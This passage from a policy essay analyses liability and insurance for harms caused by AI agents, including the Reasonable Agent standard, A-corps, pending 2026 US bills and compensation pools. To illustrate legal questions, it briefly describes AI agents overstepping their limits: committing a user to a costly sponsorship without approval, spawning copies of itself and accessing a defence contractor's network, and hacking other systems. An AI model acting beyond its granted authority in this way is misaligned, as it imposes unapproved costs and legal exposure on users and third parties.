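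Joint and several liability gives A a reason to check that B is insured. In the warehouse fire, A was 10% to blame, and B's insolvency raised A's bill from $8,000 to $20,000. If such a fire happens once in 100,000 bookings, the extra $12,000 adds $0.12 to A's expected cost per booking. Suppose it costs A $30 to confirm that B has insurance. The check is worthwhile only if A makes more than 250 bookings through B, so the rule would encourage regular customers to vet their partners but give occasional customers little reason to do so.

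With the presumption, D would at least know whom to sue. The developer would also have a reason to keep records, since it could avoid liability by showing that another firm was at fault. In the fire, though, it is unclear which agent organised the work. A's agent started the search for storage, but B's agent chose the warehouse. The presumption would also fall on the developer, even though the hazard field was missing because of B's setting. If the law instead presumed that the organising agent's deployer was responsible, a firm could hire a company with no assets to do the organising.

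Srinivasan also wants regulators to require a log at every handoff between agents, recording which agent acted, which developer built it, what instructions it received and what it produced. These logs would raise r in the negligence example. They should also record who deployed the agent and which settings the deployer chose.

### The "Reasonable Agent" standard

Courts have no settled standard of care for agents. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, proposes a "Reasonable Agent" standard with four requirements:

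- Before a high-risk action, the agent describes what it plans to do and gets confirmation.
- When people may rely on its advice, the agent shows its sources and how uncertain it is.
- During long tasks, the agent checks that it is still pursuing the user's goal.
- The developer or deployer keeps tamper-evident records of prompts, tool calls, approvals and permissions.

Yao gives the example of a man who asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. Yao would have a court use the log to see whether the man had a real chance to approve the payment. If the system had no spending cap or confirmation step, the developer, the tool provider or the deployer might be liable. If the man had knowingly given the agent blanket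 authority to make contracts, he would share the blame.

A court could apply this standard by checking whether the safeguards existed, without judging whether a model's output was reasonable. That should make carelessness easier to prove. Yao would also let a court hold missing or selective logs against whoever controlled the logging. Otherwise a firm could protect itself by recording as little as possible.

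The standard is harder to apply to trade between firms. Yao counts an action as high-risk if it is legally consequential or affects a third party, which describes every purchase. Even A's strict agent would fail the standard if it were read literally, because the agent places orders below $5,000 without approval. Yao accepts spending caps as one way to meet the requirement, so A's threshold might be enough, but a court would have to decide how high a cap could be.

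Yao focuses on a person using someone else's product and often shifts responsibility from the user to the "developer or deployer". B gives the instructions as the user and chooses the settings as the deployer, so the standard does not settle how B and its developer should share a loss. Yao also acknowledges that logs become harder to interpret when agents delegate to each other.

### Which entity to hold liable

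*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical person who lets an AI assistant improve a slow internet connection. The assistant launches 17 copies of itself, which consult several other companies' agents. Three months later, FBI agents arrive because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the AI agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the one that authorised the connection to the contractor.

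Arbel and colleagues distinguish "thin" identity, which ties each action to a responsible human, from "thick" identity, which sorts agents into lasting units with coherent goals. They argue that the law will need thick identity because it will sometimes have to penalise the agent itself. They compare the agent to an employee who commits a crime for private reasons. The employer may have had no practical way to prevent the crime, but the employee could have chosen not to commit it.

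One proposed solution is the "A-corp", a company owned by identifiable humans and run by AI agents. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued by injured parties. An action would count as the company's only if it carried the company's digital certificate. Paying damages would leave the agents less money for their goals, so they would have a reason to avoid causing harm and to delegate only to agents they trusted. Badly run A-corps would eventually run out of money.

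When a known firm runs an agent, claimants can already sue that firm. Keith quotes Aaron Rieke, a former US Federal Trade Commission official, as saying, "The lawyers aren't coming for the model; they're coming for your company". An A-corp would be more useful when no firm is clearly behind an agent.

But an A-corp with $15,000 in assets would have the same weak incentives as B did. An owner might create one to protect its other assets from claims over a risky agent. Arbel and colleagues would allow owners to be held liable if they could reasonably have prevented the harm. This would discourage the tactic, but victims would again have to prove fault. Requiring each A-corp to hold enough capital or insurance would address the problem more directly. The scheme also assumes that agents care about keeping resources, but an agent that exists only for one short task may not.

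### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the bill would make a developer civilly and criminally liable if it failed to implement reasonable safeguards when it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack. An operator would be liable if it knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused damage or loss by hacking. Federal and state attorneys general could sue to block violations.

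The rule for developers resembles negligence. It could avoid an obstacle in the Hugging Face case, where nobody at OpenAI had asked the models to enter Hugging Face's systems. The rule for operators is narrower, because carelessness alone would not make a deployer liable. It is also unclear whose recklessness would count, since software has no state of mind in law. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports that Hawley had earlier described a test based on the user's conduct, covering people who deploy agents "in a reckless way".

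The bill would not help a buyer whose bearings went to someone else, or D after the fire. It is easily confused with the AI AGENT Act (S. 5051), which would have NIST identify or develop standards for delegating authority to agents. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) expects the AGENT Act to leave open questions about who pays when an agent exceeds its authority.

### The SAFE AI Act and other drafts

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Act on 19 November 2026. The outline includes civil penalties for violations and federal requirements that states could exceed (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). A later discussion draft would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take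 against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

If this means liability without fault, D could recover from a developer without proving that anyone was careless. But when the fault lies in a deployer's settings, the developer would pay for a choice it did not make, and the deployer would have less reason to fix the settings. The developer could respond by locking the settings or by requiring its customers to reimburse it.

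Some contracts already shift responsibility to customers. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) describes a major AI provider whose terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. This makes sense for settings the customer controls, but not for a flaw only the developer can fix.

Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026) explains that Senator Marsha Blackburn's March 2026 draft would make a developer and a deployer jointly and severally liable if both contributed to the harm. The draft would also make contract terms that unreasonably limit liability unenforceable. Of these federal proposals, it comes closest to covering losses that a flawed model and lax settings cause together.

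Two other proposals focus on developers. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue them (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The AI LEAD Act would classify AI systems as products, which would settle one of the doubts about product liability claims (Office of Sen. Josh Hawley, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*).

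None of these proposals was law in early December 2026. The SAFE AI Act had one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. President Trump has repeatedly rejected additional AI regulation. Bills that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse, and sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that it is unclear what form the Democrats' work on AI will take.

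### How insurance could reward stronger controls

Once B has liability insurance, the insurer pays for B's mistakes, so B has little reason to buy the software unless it lowers the premium. Suppose B faces strict liability with the defence, and A makes its calls. A premium that just covered expected claims would be $12,000 without the software and $4,000 with it, so B would spend $6,000 on the software to save $8,000. But if the insurer could not verify the software and gave a discount of less than $6,000, B would do better without it.

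An insurer may be able to check B's controls better than A can. B might show an insurer logs and settings that it would not show a customer, and one inspection could serve all of B's customers. An insurer also sees claims from many firms, so it can learn which controls prevent losses. Yao suggests lower premiums for systems that meet the Reasonable Agent standard and surcharges for those that let agents drift from their instructions.

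Some cover of this kind is already on sale. AIUC links its insurance to its audits. Yao notes that HSB, part of the reinsurer Munich Re, announced AI liability insurance for small businesses in March 2026.

### Exclusions, thin data and correlated claims

A firm's ordinary business insurance may not cover its agent. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional clauses in January 2026 that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. For some professional and management policies, the insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion that applies to almost any use of AI.

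Even without an exclusion, a general liability policy mainly covers injury and property damage. It might pay for D's machinery but not for the income A loses when its production line stops. Insurers also rarely cover criminal penalties, so a developer could not expect insurance to pay a fine under the Hawley–Murphy bill.

Insurers also have little data for setting discounts. An insurer would need to observe about 180 firms with the software and 180 without it for a year to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 4% yearly loss rate from a 12% one with a standard statistical test. If losses were ten times rarer, it would need about 1,900 of each. Many firms would change their models or settings during that year, so the results could be out of date by the time the insurer had them.

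Shared failures cause a different problem, because many customers may claim at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 4% yearly chance of a $100,000 claim. The insurer expects about $4 million in claims a year. If the losses are independent, claims exceed about $5.5 million in only one year in 100.

Now suppose about half of each firm's risk comes from a flaw in a shared model, and the flaw affects every firm at once in one year out of 50. Claims still average about $4 million a year, but in the bad year they reach $100 million. To pay these claims, the insurer needs about $94.5 million more in capital. If capital costs 5% a year, this adds about $4,700 to each firm's $4,000 premium.

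The insurer could cap its total payout, but customers would then lack cover when they most needed it. It could also charge more to firms that use the most popular model, which would encourage firms to use different models.

### Compulsory cover and a shared pool

Compulsory insurance could correct the incentives of a firm with few assets. If B had to buy full cover, it would pay $12,000 a year without the software or $10,000 with it, including the software's cost. B would choose the software even though it had only $15,000 to lose, and A could recover the whole $100,000. The incentive depends on the insurer checking that B has installed the software. A law that required cover but let insurers charge everyone the same price would compensate A without improving B's controls.

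Private insurers may be unable to cover the largest losses. Keith reports that a panel in Washington in October 2026 discussed a scheme based on the Price-Anderson Act, the 1957 US law on nuclear accidents. Under the Act, each reactor operator must buy a set amount of private insurance. If an accident costs more than this insurance covers, all the operators contribute to a second layer of compensation, up to a limit.

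Suppose five AI developers formed such a pool and shared large losses equally. If one developer's carelessness caused $1 billion in losses above its private cover, it would pay only $200 million. This would weaken its incentive to take care, but the others would have a reason to monitor it because each would also pay $200 million. US nuclear operators have inspected each other through an industry body since the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. AI developers might resist showing rivals their systems, and closer cooperation could raise antitrust concerns. Hawley opposes giving AI companies an antitrust exemption.

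The nuclear power industry is also easier to organise than the AI industry. The United States has fewer than 100 operating power reactors, all licensed, while anyone can launch an agent or modify an open-weight model. An accident at one reactor usually leaves the other operators able to pay, but a flaw in widely used AI software could hurt several contributors to a pool at once. A pool therefore seems better suited to rare attacks by agents from a few large developers than to everyday losses caused by deployers' settings.

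### Too much care, small firms and untraceable harm

Strong liability rules can make firms take too much care. Suppose that, with the software and the calls in place, a further control would cost B $3,500 a year and cut the chance of loss from 4% to 1%. It would reduce the expected loss by only $3,000, so it is not worth buying. But if a court would call B negligent without it, B would buy it anyway to avoid an expected liability of $4,000. Strict liability avoids this error because the control would reduce B's expected liability by only $3,000, so B would not buy it.

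Strict liability might lead a developer to withdraw a useful product, because the developer would pay for every harm its customers' agents cause but receive only part of the product's benefit. Raising prices or limiting risky uses could reduce this problem while keeping the product available.

Compulsory cover would also be hard on small firms. A seller that earned $8,000 a year from using an agent, before paying for insurance and the software, could not afford the $10,000. It would be reasonable for that seller to stop using the agent if the premium reflected the harm it was likely to cause. But if the insurer also charged $5,000 for an inspection, a seller earning $12,000 would stop too, while the fee would make little difference to a large firm. Exempting small firms would help them but would encourage large ones to run risky agents through small subsidiaries.

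Some harms cannot be traced to anyone's fault, and better records will not help a victim prove fault if they show that every firm acted reasonably. The victim could then recover only under strict liability, from a compensation fund or from its own insurance.

A fund could compensate victims of untraceable losses through a levy on every transaction. If those losses averaged $0.80 a booking, the levy would be $0.80 for careful and careless firms alike, so no firm would have a new reason to improve its controls. If A instead insured its own production line, its insurer could charge less when A bought from suppliers with better controls, which would give A a reason to choose them. D could not reduce its risk in the same way, because it did not choose the firms whose agents stored solvent next door.
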